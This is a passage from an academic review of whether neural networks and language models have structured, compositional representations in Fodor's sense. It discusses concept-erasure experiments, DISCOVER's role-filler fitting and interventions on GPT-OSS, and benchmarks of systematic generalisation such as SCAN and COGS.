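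The image networks may have got worse at everything after further rounds because their concepts were entangled, as the `is_causal` test implies, or because the method removed much more than the concept. Comparing the damage with that from removing random directions would have helped to show which explanation was right.

### Does the network have a symbol for each combination?

Lovering and Pavlick suggest another explanation for the failure. A network might represent OVAL and HORIZONTAL but also have a separate symbol for horizontal ovals, and the naming classifier might use only that symbol.

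Better erasure would not necessarily turn this failure into a pass. Consider a network with one unit for each combination of two layouts and two shapes. Its average representation is (½, ½, 0, 0) for horizontal pictures and (0, 0, ½, ½) for vertical ones. Removing the direction in which these differ has the following effect:

| Picture | Before | After removing layout |
|---|---|---|
| horizontal oval | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (¾, −¼, ¼, ¼) |
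| horizontal rectangle | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−¼, ¾, ¼, ¼) |
| vertical oval | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (¼, ¼, ¾, −¼) |
| vertical rectangle | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (¼, ¼, −¼, ¾) |

Horizontal and vertical pictures now have the same average, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a new linear probe trained in the usual way would learn nothing about layout. A shape probe still works, because adding the first and third numbers and subtracting the other two gives 1 for every oval and −1 for every rectangle. But the largest number is still in its original place, so a classifier that picks the most active unit labels every picture correctly.

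This network consists entirely of the unrelated nodes that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized, yet it passes `is_modular`. It correctly fails `is_causal`, because it has no separate HORIZONTAL for the name to depend on. The example also shows why linear erasure can be too weak even when the naming classifier is linear. A linear probe cannot detect layout across all the pictures but can easily detect it among the ovals alone. Ravfogel and colleagues mention the same problem with gender, which may be undetectable among people from many professions but detectable among the nurses.

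If the five image networks had symbols for whole combinations, they must also have had something more general. If they had nothing else, a layout probe trained only on ovals would have learned nothing about the units for rectangles, but Lovering and Pavlick's probes worked fairly well on shapes they weren't trained on.

Whether that would satisfy Fodor depends on how the symbols are connected. He holds that tokening BROWN COW involves tokening BROWN. Even two symbols that always appear together do not meet this condition if they do so only because the same picture activates both.

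Jiang found one network with a similar pattern. After he removed 23 directions, a new probe did no better than chance at telling whether the number of 1s was odd or even, but the network still solved the task. It may have stored the information in a nonlinear form. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a way to erase such information, using nonlinear probes to decide what to remove. But Jiang points out that in earlier work, preventing one nonlinear classifier from finding information did not prevent another from finding it. A concept may therefore remain in a network even when several classifiers fail to find it.

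### Are the parts combined in an earlier layer?

The ablation may also have come too late. A network might represent HORIZONTAL, OVAL and SMOOTH in its early layers, combine them into a single symbol for "dax", and use only that symbol at the end. Lovering and Pavlick would then have removed the constituents from the final output after the network had already used them.

They looked for signs of this by training layout, shape and stroke probes at every layer and combining the probes' answers into a name. They also trained a new classifier at each layer to name the pictures directly. If names depend on the constituents, the classifier should not succeed at a layer where the probes fail, and the two methods should have similar error rates.

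This is roughly what happened. The constituents became detectable before the composite concepts did, and the two accuracies were close for most networks. The direct classifier was often slightly more accurate, especially in the networks without pretraining, so it must have classified some pictures correctly when at least one of the probes was wrong.

The individual errors did not match nearly as well. If the shape probe mistakes a dax's ovals for rectangles, the classifier should call the picture a "blick". Lovering and Pavlick measured this agreement on a scale from 0, for unrelated answers, to 1, for answers that determine each other. It was low until the final layer, except possibly in CLIP's vision transformer. In most networks, then, the probes and the classifier made about the same number of errors but on different pictures.

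Lovering and Pavlick call this result inconclusive. If a layer hardly distinguishes ovals from rectangles, the probe and the classifier may both predict at close to chance, and their predictions will then differ even if they rely on the same poor information. The researchers also trained both tools, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that the network itself combines the constituents in this way.

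An intervention in the earlier layers would be a better test. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) intervened this way in a vision transformer that counts objects. They replaced the middle-layer representation of a square that was the only object in a picture with the representation of the same square from a picture with two objects. The network changed its answer from 1 to 2, although probes could recover little about the total from such representations. In the final layers, probes recovered the total more than 90% of the time, but swapping the representations had no effect.

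Huang and Chang tested only one network, mostly on very simple pictures, and they studied counting rather than combining concepts. Still, their results show that information can be easiest to find after it has stopped affecting the network's behaviour. Lovering and Pavlick searched mostly in the final output, so they could also have found information that no longer affected behaviour.

### Switching off part of the network

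Lepori and colleagues searched the network's weights for a subset, or *subnetwork*, that could detect "inside" but not "touching", and switched it off. This meant they didn't have to choose a layer. They judged the effect of the ablation by the network's answers, without using a probe.

This comes closer to testing modularity and causation together, and the results were more favourable than in 2022. In some combinations of task and network, every trained network seemed to use separable parts for the two properties. Other combinations gave mixed results. In an image network that had to combine whether shapes were touching with how many there were, a small subnetwork handled touching, but number detection was spread more widely.

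To check whether the search itself had created these abilities, the researchers repeated it in networks with random weights. All but three sets of results differed significantly from these controls. Pretraining made the separation more reliable in language networks, but there was no sign that it helped with images.

However, a subnetwork that detects "inside" is a process, whereas Fodor's constituents are symbols. Switching the subnetwork off shows that the network's answers depend on a separable operation, but not that the operation produces a token of INSIDE that other processes could use, for instance to represent a shape that is inside one thing and beside another.

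### Does the failure of 2022 still stand?

The measurements are still valid, but they no longer support the conclusion that the constituents played no causal part in the networks' answers. That conclusion depends on the ablation having removed the concept, and Jiang's results make it doubtful that one round of nullspace projection did so. The later experiments don't show that the original five networks pass the test, because none of them tested the same five networks.

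The naming classifier could also have caused the failure. Vegner and colleagues point out that a system with systematic representations can still be unable to use them if a later component is not systematic. For the three pretrained image networks, only the naming classifier had learned the names. It may have learned to rely on whatever was most convenient in the final output, including features of whole combinations, even if the network also contained usable constituents.

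A new experiment could distinguish the main explanations by using LEACE to remove the layout, first from the final output and then from an earlier layer:

| What the name depends on | Names after removing layout from the final output | Names after removing it from an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| a second copy of the layout in the final output | wrong layout about as often as guessing | probably the same |
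| separate symbols for combinations throughout the network | still correct | still correct |
| symbols for combinations, built from constituents in an earlier layer | still correct | wrong layout about as often as guessing |

Later layers might rebuild the layout from nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves. Belrose and colleagues therefore also describe a procedure that removes a concept from every layer in turn.

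A stronger eraser would not always improve the test. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) considers erasure that has to hold separately within each group of examples. If a researcher removed the layout this way within every combination of shape and stroke, daxes, slups and surps would all have the same average representation. The naming classifier would then have to guess among them even in the network with one unit per combination, so that network would pass the test despite having no separate HORIZONTAL.

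## Do language models represent words as filling roles in a structure?

DISCOVER, a method that McCoy and colleagues applied to language models in August 2026, replaces a network's own vector with one built from fillers and roles, whereas ablation tries to remove a concept from the network's own vector. If the network still gives the right answer after the replacement, a representation made entirely of role-filler pairs is enough for the task.

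Lovering and Pavlick's tests could not examine this kind of structure, because the properties that make up a dax have no roles to fill.

### Fitting and replacing a vector

McCoy and colleagues explain the method with a small network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, receives only this vector and writes the reversed list. The vector must therefore record both the letters and their positions. Ten copies of the network reversed new lists perfectly, and the researchers then analysed their vectors as follows:

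1. Assign each letter in a list a role, such as "first" or "last".
2. Give every letter and every role its own vector of adjustable numbers.
3. Take the tensor product of each letter's vector and its role's vector, add up the products, and apply a linear transformation to the sum.
4. Adjust all the numbers, including those in the transformation, until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
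5. Build vectors for new lists in the same way and feed them to the decoder, which has not changed.

The *approximation accuracy* is the share of new lists for which the decoder then produces exactly the right output.

The linear transformation can resize, stretch and rotate the sum. This matters because a network may not store each letter in separate numbers. Suppose that A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, and that a network encodes a pair of letters by their sum and their difference. It encodes CA as (4, 2) and AC as (4, −2), and each number depends on both letters. But replacing C with B in first place always adds (−1, −1), whatever the second letter is, and replacing A with B in second place always adds (1, −1), whatever the first letter is. This code is as regular as one that lists the letters side by side, and DISCOVER treats the two codes as equivalent.

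A good fit is informative because tensor products have to satisfy strict rules. If the roles are "first", "second" and so on, then the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would break this rule.

### Choosing the roles

The fillers in a list are easy to identify, but there are several reasonable ways to define the roles. McCoy and colleagues call each of these a *role scheme*. For the list Q M Z C, the five schemes they compared are:

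| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
| Wickelroles | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| bag of words | present | present | present | present |

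Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, identify a letter's position by its neighbours. A bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so it records which letters are in the list but not their order.

For the reversing networks, bidirectional roles gave an approximation accuracy of at least 99.98% in all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. The bag of words failed, as expected if the network's vectors record order.

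### From digit lists to language models

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method under a different name. They applied it to recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time, and trained them to reproduce lists of up to six digits. Bidirectional roles gave an accuracy above 0.99 for networks that read from left to right. Left-to-right roles scored 0.87 and right-to-left roles 0.11. For networks that read in both directions, none of the six schemes they tried worked well, so the method can fail. (Those networks were also worse at the task, reproducing only 83% of lists.)

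The results for language were much weaker. McCoy and colleagues analysed four networks that other researchers had trained on ordinary sentences, and found that a bag of words approximated most of them nearly as well as any structured scheme. The clearest exceptions came when the vectors were used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one network, a classifier gave the same judgment for the fitted and original vectors 76% of the time when the roles were positions in a grammatical tree, compared with 58% for a bag of words.

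The 2018 paper suggests that these networks had little need for word order. It tests whether the task matters by training a network to sort digits into ascending order, where the original order is irrelevant. The bag of words scored 0.89 for this network, close to the best scheme's 0.92, but zero for networks that reproduced the list. A failure to find structure in one network may therefore reflect a task that doesn't require it rather than a general limit on neural networks.

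In the 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues extended the list experiments to four network designs and three tasks. The tasks were copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. With bidirectional roles, the mean approximation accuracy was at least 0.973 in all 12 combinations of design and task, and above 0.99 in 11 of them.

The ordinary transformer was a weak test because it keeps one vector for each letter, so it may never have to combine several letters in one vector. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a version whose decoder could use only the vector at the first position, so that vector had to hold the whole list. This version produced the lowest score, 0.973 for reversing, which is still very high.

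Wickelroles did worse than bidirectional roles in every combination, even though the Wickelrole scheme has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has 21. More roles mean more adjustable numbers, which alone might have made Wickelroles fit better.

### The vector at the full stop

Language models also keep a separate vector for each input token, so they have no single vector for a whole sentence. But in the models that McCoy and colleagues studied, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can contain information about the whole sentence. Previous studies had found that such information does collect there.

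McCoy and colleagues examined the full stop's vector in seven models, including Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at five layers each. They first trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from this vector. The network reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. It was usually right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of the time for more varied sentences. A reconstruction counted as right only if every word was correct.

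They then gave vectors built by DISCOVER to this separate network. For the simple sentences, three roles (subject, verb and object) were enough for a perfect score. The vectors therefore distinguish the spy from the poet, but they could do so by grammatical role or by word position, because the subject was always the second word and the object always the last.

McCoy and colleagues used sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer" to separate position from grammar. Bidirectional position fitted the vectors substantially better than syntactic role. To check whether this was because the separate network had to write the words in order, they also trained networks to write out the sentence's grammatical structure, and linear position still fitted better.

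This is only partial support for a structured representation in Fodor's sense. In "The spy helped the poet", the word "spy" has one word before it and three after it. In "The tall spy helped the poet", it has two before it, so a linear scheme gives it a different role, although it is the subject of both sentences. The vectors at the full stop therefore seem to contain something closer to an ordered list of words than to a set of grammatical relations.

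In the varied sentences, the separate network was more accurate with the fitted vectors than with the real ones it had learned from. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure that DISCOVER reproduces cleanly, and they use this to argue that networks are approximately symbolic. But DISCOVER builds its vectors from the actual words and positions, so it can restore details that are too faint to recover from a particular real vector. The 0.96 accuracy therefore shows that DISCOVER has the right structure for the separate network to read, but doesn't show that GPT-OSS's own vectors contain that structure as clearly.

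These experiments also leave open whether the language models use what is at the full stop, since a separate network did all the reading.

### Replacing GPT-OSS's representation of a problem

McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS itself, in a version with about 20 billion parameters, on six tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
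| running code | add "Q" to the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| present tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
| questions | The spy will help the poet. | Will the spy help the poet? |

The actual problems were often harder. The code defined two functions and two lists, and GPT-OSS had to work out which function applied to which list. The sentences could include adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses. GPT-OSS answered 76% of the syllogisms correctly, 94% of the passives, and more than 96% of the problems in every other task.

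The researchers replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for every token of the problem, in all 25 layers, with DISCOVER's vectors, and let GPT-OSS write its answer from them. They left the vectors for the prompt's instructions and worked examples unchanged. Because the replacements covered every layer, information that GPT-OSS would normally work out while reading the problem could affect the answer only if DISCOVER's vectors also contained it.

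Under the most successful role scheme, each input token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones, and an earlier word's role depends on the position of the vector that contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in a role that means "subject noun, in the vector of the object noun", while the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in a different role. The scheme uses different roles because a word like "tall" in "the tall poet helped the spy" should affect the vector at "poet", the noun it describes, differently from the vector at "spy".

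With these roles, GPT-OSS performed almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector contained only its own word did worse, so GPT-OSS evidently combines several words in one vector. On the three language tasks, the grammatical scheme did only slightly better than one based on linear position.

Each term in DISCOVER's sum for the arithmetic problem depends on one number or operator and its role, so a partial result such as −18 has no term of its own. Surprisingly, GPT-OSS could still reach −11 almost as often as usual. This suggests that it can do much of the calculation after reading the problem, though it may normally do some of it earlier. DISCOVER shows which representations are sufficient for an answer, but the model's usual representations may contain more.

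### Moving "polite" from the object to the subject

Replacing all the vectors at once does not show that GPT-OSS responds to each part separately. To test that, McCoy and colleagues used *constituent surgery*, an intervention that Soulos and colleagues introduced in 2020. They took the network's real vector, subtracted the vector for one role-filler pair, and added the vector for another.

Suppose that GPT-OSS reads "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and has to put it in the present tense. To move the adjective, the researchers make this change:

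new vector = old vector − (polite as object adjective) + (polite as subject adjective)

Each expression in brackets is a vector that DISCOVER learned. GPT-OSS should now answer "The polite economists stop the tourists", although the sentence in its prompt has not changed. It gave the expected answer 98% of the time for adjectives in the present-tense task.

| Intervention on GPT-OSS | Accuracy |
|---|---|
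| replace a number, as from −2 + 3 × −4 to −2 + 8 × −4 | 0.978 |
| swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of intervention, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. Most of the kinds in the table scored higher, so some others must have been less reliable. The same method worked almost perfectly on the small networks that handled lists of letters.

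These results are stronger evidence for constituents than Feng and Steinhardt's binding labels, which linked words that already had separate vectors. Here the researchers changed one word's contribution to vectors that also contained other words, and the rest of the answer usually stayed intact. The word's contribution can be recombined with others and affects the model's behaviour.

GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector but spread information about its position over the whole sentence. A word affects the vectors of all later input tokens, so the researchers normally edited those too. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", they edited the vectors at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop. When they edited only the word's own vector, replacing a filler worked almost as well, but changing a role became substantially less accurate.

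Whether a classical theorist would accept this as a token of POLITE with a role depends on what counts as a constituent. The word's identity is reasonably easy to locate, but its role, "subject adjective", is a pattern across many vectors. On Fodor and McLaughlin's stricter view, the structure may therefore not be present in any one vector. If a constituent only has to be recoverable and affect behaviour, the interventions are strong evidence that GPT-OSS represents POLITE as a constituent.

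### Grammar or word order?

The interventions might work simply by moving a word to another place in line, especially since linear position fitted the language tasks well. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same linear change but different grammatical changes. One edit turns the first sentence below into the second:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
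- The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian.

The other edit does the same for these sentences:

- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian.

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place. The first moves it out of a phrase that modifies the subject and into the object, while the second moves it out of the object and into a phrase that modifies the object. If GPT-OSS used only linear order, either edit would work equally well on either sentence.

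When the edit matched the sentence's grammar, it worked 94% to 100% of the time across eight sets of such pairs. Mismatched edits almost never worked in most sets, but with relative clauses they sometimes did, up to 61% of the time in the worst case. GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical roles, but they are partly mixed up with word order. This differs from the result at the full stop, perhaps because the tasks here required GPT-OSS to rearrange sentences, or because the researchers looked at all the vectors rather than one.

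The information that the researchers edited must have come from what GPT-OSS learned, not from a built-in position signal. Some transformers add a built-in vector for each position to the word's vector, and an intervention could work by altering that. But GPT-OSS uses position only when its attention heads compare input tokens.

### Pairs withheld from the fitting

A network could pass all these tests without binding words to roles. Even if it had an unrelated code for each pairing of word and role, a researcher could subtract one code and add another.

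DISCOVER can fit such a network too, because with long enough filler and role vectors it can learn a separate code for every pair, despite the tensor products in its formula. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted it again while withholding certain pairs. For instance, they left out every list with A in first place or C in third, then tested DISCOVER on lists that contained these pairs. DISCOVER can infer the code for C in third place from the other examples if the network combines a general code for C with a general code for third place, but not if the network has a separate code for each pair.

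To see what counts as success, take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose that DISCOVER has never received A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. The best it could do without real binding would be to put M, Q and W in the right places and guess the order of the other three letters. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so it would be right one time in six. With *n* withheld pairs, the chance of success is 1/*n*!, where *n*! is the product of all the whole numbers up to *n*:

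| Withheld pairs in an example | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

We learn nothing from an example with one withheld pair, because only one letter and one place are left over, so a guess would have to be correct. This standard is generous to guessing, since it assumes DISCOVER can identify the missing fillers and never puts a familiar one in the wrong place.

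McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two encoders they had built. One used tensor products, and the other assigned each pair a random, unrelated vector. DISCOVER fitted both well when no pairs were new. When pairs were withheld, it succeeded on the first encoder and failed completely on the second. So high approximation accuracy is evidence of binding only when the pairs were withheld.

Nearly all the trained networks were well above chance when an example contained several withheld pairs. The exceptions were:

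- the ordinary transformer that alternated letters from the two ends of a list
- GPT-OSS on arithmetic
- the first layer of some of the language models, when the researchers tested the full stop

Some of the other small networks beat chance on average but varied widely from one run to the next.

The arithmetic result is the most important exception because GPT-OSS did well on that task. In the examples that McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method, with two withheld pairs each, DISCOVER scored 0.43 on arithmetic, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. It scored 0.94 on syllogisms and 1.00 on the other four tasks. GPT-OSS may have separate codes for numbers in different positions. DISCOVER may also have had too few examples to find a regularity, because there are only ten digits, far fewer than the words in the sentence tasks, and the researchers withheld three digits from each position.

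DISCOVER also needed a penalty, added by McCoy and colleagues, that encourages it to use fewer dimensions for its filler and role vectors, so that pairs have to share information. In tuning examples from three of the language models, with five withheld pairs each, accuracy at the full stop was zero without the penalty and 0.86 to 0.90 with it. The penalty does not make the positive result an artefact, since no penalty could let DISCOVER predict a random code it had never received. However, a failure on withheld pairs could come from the fitting procedure as easily as from the network.

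The researchers withheld pairs only from DISCOVER. The networks' training data had no such restriction and may have included every pair many times. In Vegner and colleagues' terms, this tests for systematic representations rather than systematic behaviour, and a network that passes may still generalise badly to words in new positions.

### How much the fit can show

The researchers have to propose the roles. For GPT-OSS, they used their knowledge of each task to define roles such as "second element of the list *y*" or "adjective modifying the object". This biases the search towards structures that people already know, although a bad proposal would normally fit badly. Soulos and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network can learn the role scheme itself, but McCoy and colleagues chose not to do this, to focus on how a network represents structure rather than which structure it represents.

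Proposed roles can fit a network well even if the network doesn't use every distinction in them. For example, if a network recorded only how many letters come before each letter, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because DISCOVER can give the same vector to all roles with the same number of preceding letters. Finding the simplest adequate scheme would require removing distinctions until the fit got worse, which McCoy and colleagues did not do. They also proposed the same roles for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, though they acknowledged that different layers probably encode different things.

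DISCOVER does not identify the exact method of binding. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed several ways of combining filler and role vectors besides the tensor product, some of which produce a vector the same length as the originals. McCoy and colleagues point out that the main ones are all special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear transformation. A successful fit therefore supports the whole family of methods. Which one a model uses matters little for Fodor's criteria, because they all bind a reusable filler to a reusable role.

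A more serious limit is that the tasks are narrow. The inputs followed templates, the researchers chose words that GPT-OSS reads as single input tokens, and a simple program could solve every problem. Ordinary conversation also depends on tone, plausibility and associations between words. If a vector holds all of this information, DISCOVER's replacement for it could lose much of that information without changing the score, as long as GPT-OSS still put the verb in the present tense.

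Finally, the method describes finished vectors and does not explain how a network produces them. Most networks have no component that calculates a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that these networks calculate one another way. Fodor and Pylyshyn required both structured symbols and operations that depend on their structure. The interventions show that GPT-OSS's later processing responds to the roles, but they do not show what that processing is.

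### Do words combine into phrases?

Fodor would count POLITE ECONOMISTS as a constituent of "The polite economists stopped the tourists", along with POLITE and ECONOMISTS. DISCOVER gave each word its own role in the sentence and had no filler for the phrase, so to move a relative clause, the researchers had to edit many role-filler pairs, one word at a time. A tensor product can hold a phrase as a single filler, but McCoy and colleagues leave that extension to future work. Their results support the view that words are constituents of sentences, but provide much less evidence about phrases.

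In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) merged the vectors of the input tokens that make up a linguistic constituent, such as a phrase, at different layers of language models. If a model had already combined the words into one meaning by some layer, merging their vectors from there on should do little harm. They tested eight models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as finding a synonym for a word or the word that fits a definition. Merging reduced performance, and they concluded that the models combine meanings across the depth of the network rather than at a particular layer.

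This counts against the idea that a model reads "polite economists", forms a single symbol for it, and then uses only that symbol. It does not contradict McCoy and colleagues' results. If a model keeps "polite" and "economists" in separate vectors, each with its own role, merging them could hurt its performance because the merged vector may no longer show which word has which role. Such a model might represent the phrase through the relations between its parts. Whether that meets Fodor's criteria depends on whether other processes can use the phrase as a unit, for instance to make the same economists the subject of one clause and the object of another.

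The choice of units also affects such experiments. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, acknowledge that their analysis of phrases depends on how they divide each phrase into parts. Similarly, Aljaafari and colleagues have to decide which input tokens to merge, and McCoy and colleagues have to decide which roles to use.

Language models often split a word into several input tokens, a case McCoy and colleagues avoided. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) sorted five families of models into three groups, which probably combine the tokens in different ways. They report that in some models, including Llama 3.1, adding the vectors of two tokens gave something similar to the vector of the whole word only if the model had read both tokens together. This is weak evidence of composition from independent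 parts, because a model that has read both tokens may already have put information about the whole word into the second token's vector.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the 2026 DISCOVER experiments or published a reply to them yet. Two other groups have designed probes that read similar filler-and-role information from transformers, but neither repeated the DISCOVER interventions. When the paper came out, McCoy and colleagues had released only part of their code. Analysing GPT-OSS alone took a little over 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, so checking the results on other models would also take a lot of computing.

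## Can networks handle an unlimited range of new combinations?

McCoy and colleagues withheld combinations only from DISCOVER. Testing for productivity requires withholding them from the network during training. Such a test can't prove that the network's capacity is unlimited, but it can show how far the network generalizes beyond its training data.

A network can go beyond its training data by producing a new sentence, by using a familiar word in a position where it never occurred in training, or by handling a sentence longer or more deeply nested than any training example. Networks' performance has differed greatly across these three, so a claim about "new combinations" means little unless we know what was new about them.

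Language models often produce sentences with new structures. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* cites the finding that about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training set. Some new structures are mistakes, such as "the dog are barking", but the models' new sentences mostly obey the rules of syntax.

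This is real but modest productivity. If a sentence has eight phrases and each can take ten forms, there are 100 million possible structures, so a writer who uses only familiar phrases in familiar places will often produce a new structure. The 67% figure does not show that GPT-2 could use a word in an unfamiliar role or keep nesting clauses.

Lovering and Pavlick's 18 picture names are an even weaker test of productivity. They can show whether one constituent is separable from the others, but separability is only a precondition of productivity.

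### Hadley's three levels

In 1994 Robert Hadley proposed a way to grade systematicity by comparing the test sentences with the training data. Suppose that a network learns from these five sentences:

- John loves Mary.
- Mary loves Jim.
- Jim loves John.
- Ann loves Jim.
- John knows that Jim loves Mary.

| Level | Test sentence | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| weak systematicity | Mary loves John. | Only the combination. Mary has already been a subject and John an object. |
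| quasi-systematicity | Jim knows that Mary loves John. | Mary and John have had these positions in simple sentences, but not inside a "that" clause. |
| strong systematicity | Jim knows that Mary loves Ann. | Ann has never been an object in any clause. |

By this standard, Chalmers's network for passive sentences showed weak systematicity, since its training data almost certainly included every name in both positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about people is closer to strong systematicity.

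Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity gives no productivity, because a sentence of a new length must have at least one word in a new position. They expect quasi-systematicity to give some productivity and strong systematicity to give full productivity. The last claim depends on whether "object" counts as one position at every depth or as a separate position at each depth. A network might process Ann correctly as an object in every clause up to two levels deep and still fail on "Jim knows that John knows that Mary knows that Jim loves Ann". This network isn't strongly systematic if each depth is a separate position, but if "object" is a single position, the network may be strongly systematic on every sentence it can process and still not be productive. It is safer to test new positions and new depths separately.

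### SCAN and its shortcuts

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that use only 13 words. The network has to translate each command into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks of 180 designs from scratch and held back different commands for the test:

| Commands held back | Best accuracy | Level, in Vegner and colleagues' view |
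|---|---|---|
| a random 20% | 99.8% | probably weak |
| those that take 24 to 48 actions (training stopped at 22) | 20.8% | at least quasi |
| every combination with "turn left" | 90.3% | strong, without nesting |
| every combination with "jump" | 1.2% | strong, without nesting |

In the last two tests, the networks learned "turn left" or "jump" only on its own, along with the full range of combinations for other verbs. A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice". The networks almost never worked out such combinations for "jump", but they managed with "turn left", probably because the action LTURN also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", so they had practice in combining it.

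Even the successful networks made errors that no one would expect from a symbol system. In one run, a network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought people never show such piecemeal competence.

The networks could have scored low on long commands because they stopped too early, having never produced more than 22 actions. Lake and Baroni tested this by forcing them to continue to the correct length. The best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping early was part of the problem. But accuracy still fell from about 96% for commands with 24 actions to 23% for those with 48. If each action had carried the same small risk of error, doubling the length would have reduced accuracy only to about 92%, so the networks were making more errors per action as the sequences grew.

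A high score on SCAN can also mislead. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) noticed that a network can translate most commands by moving a pointer along the words and converting each phrase in turn, without tracking what it has already written. They tested this by cutting the connections that fed each network's previous output back into it. The cut-down networks still scored 100% on the random split, and they scored over 90% on "turn left", higher than the intact networks. Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task, so the networks had to turn actions back into commands. The cut-down networks scored only 51% to 61% on the random split of this reversed task, while intact networks of the same designs scored 99.8%.

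The shortcut did not solve the "jump" test, where the cut-down networks scored below 3%. But when the researchers added just 32 different "jump" combinations to the training data, the same networks got nearly all the remaining ones right. A near-perfect score on SCAN therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a rule it could apply to anything less regular.

SCAN cannot test for unlimited productivity. Its grammar has no recursion, so no phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind, and its longest commands have nine words.

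### COGS and the cost of a format

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to English and added nesting. A network has to translate sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is a smiling done by x₁. The 24,155 training examples have deliberate gaps, and the test consists of 21 kinds of sentence that fall into them:

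- In training "hedgehog" is only ever a subject. In the test it is an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog".
- In training, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects. The test includes "The cake on the table burned".
- Training examples nest clauses or phrases at most two deep. The test goes from three deep to twelve.

Kim and Linzen trained transformers and recurrent networks with about 10 million parameters on these examples alone. Accuracy was 96% to 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds but only 16% to 35% on the gaps. It also varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

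The networks did worse on new structures than on familiar words in new positions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that handling a familiar word in a new position only requires filling a fixed template. A network that can handle "The baby liked the cake" only has to put "hedgehog" where "cake" was, but no template from training fits a sentence with twelve nested clauses.

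But part of the failure came from how the formulas were written. COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word in the sentence, so a sentence longer than any in training can require numbers that the network has never had to write, however well it has analysed the sentence. *ReCOGS* (2023) kept the meanings the same but dropped redundant symbols from the output, weakened the link between a word's position and its variable, and separated the effect of length from the effect of depth. The same kinds of network then did much better on new structures.

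The change cannot have improved the networks' grasp of meaning before training, so the original scores had measured both how well they interpreted a sentence and how well they wrote its formula in a particular notation. SLOG, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, keeps these corrections and adds 17 new cases. Vegner and colleagues consider it a good test of strong systematicity in behaviour.

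### Practice at recombining

All these networks learned one fixed language. In 2023 Lake and Baroni tried *meta-learning*, in which a network practises on many small problems instead of one large one. Each problem gives the words new meanings and shows a few examples, from which the network has to work out how to interpret new combinations. Memorising what a word meant in one problem doesn't help with the next, so the network has to learn how to recombine words.

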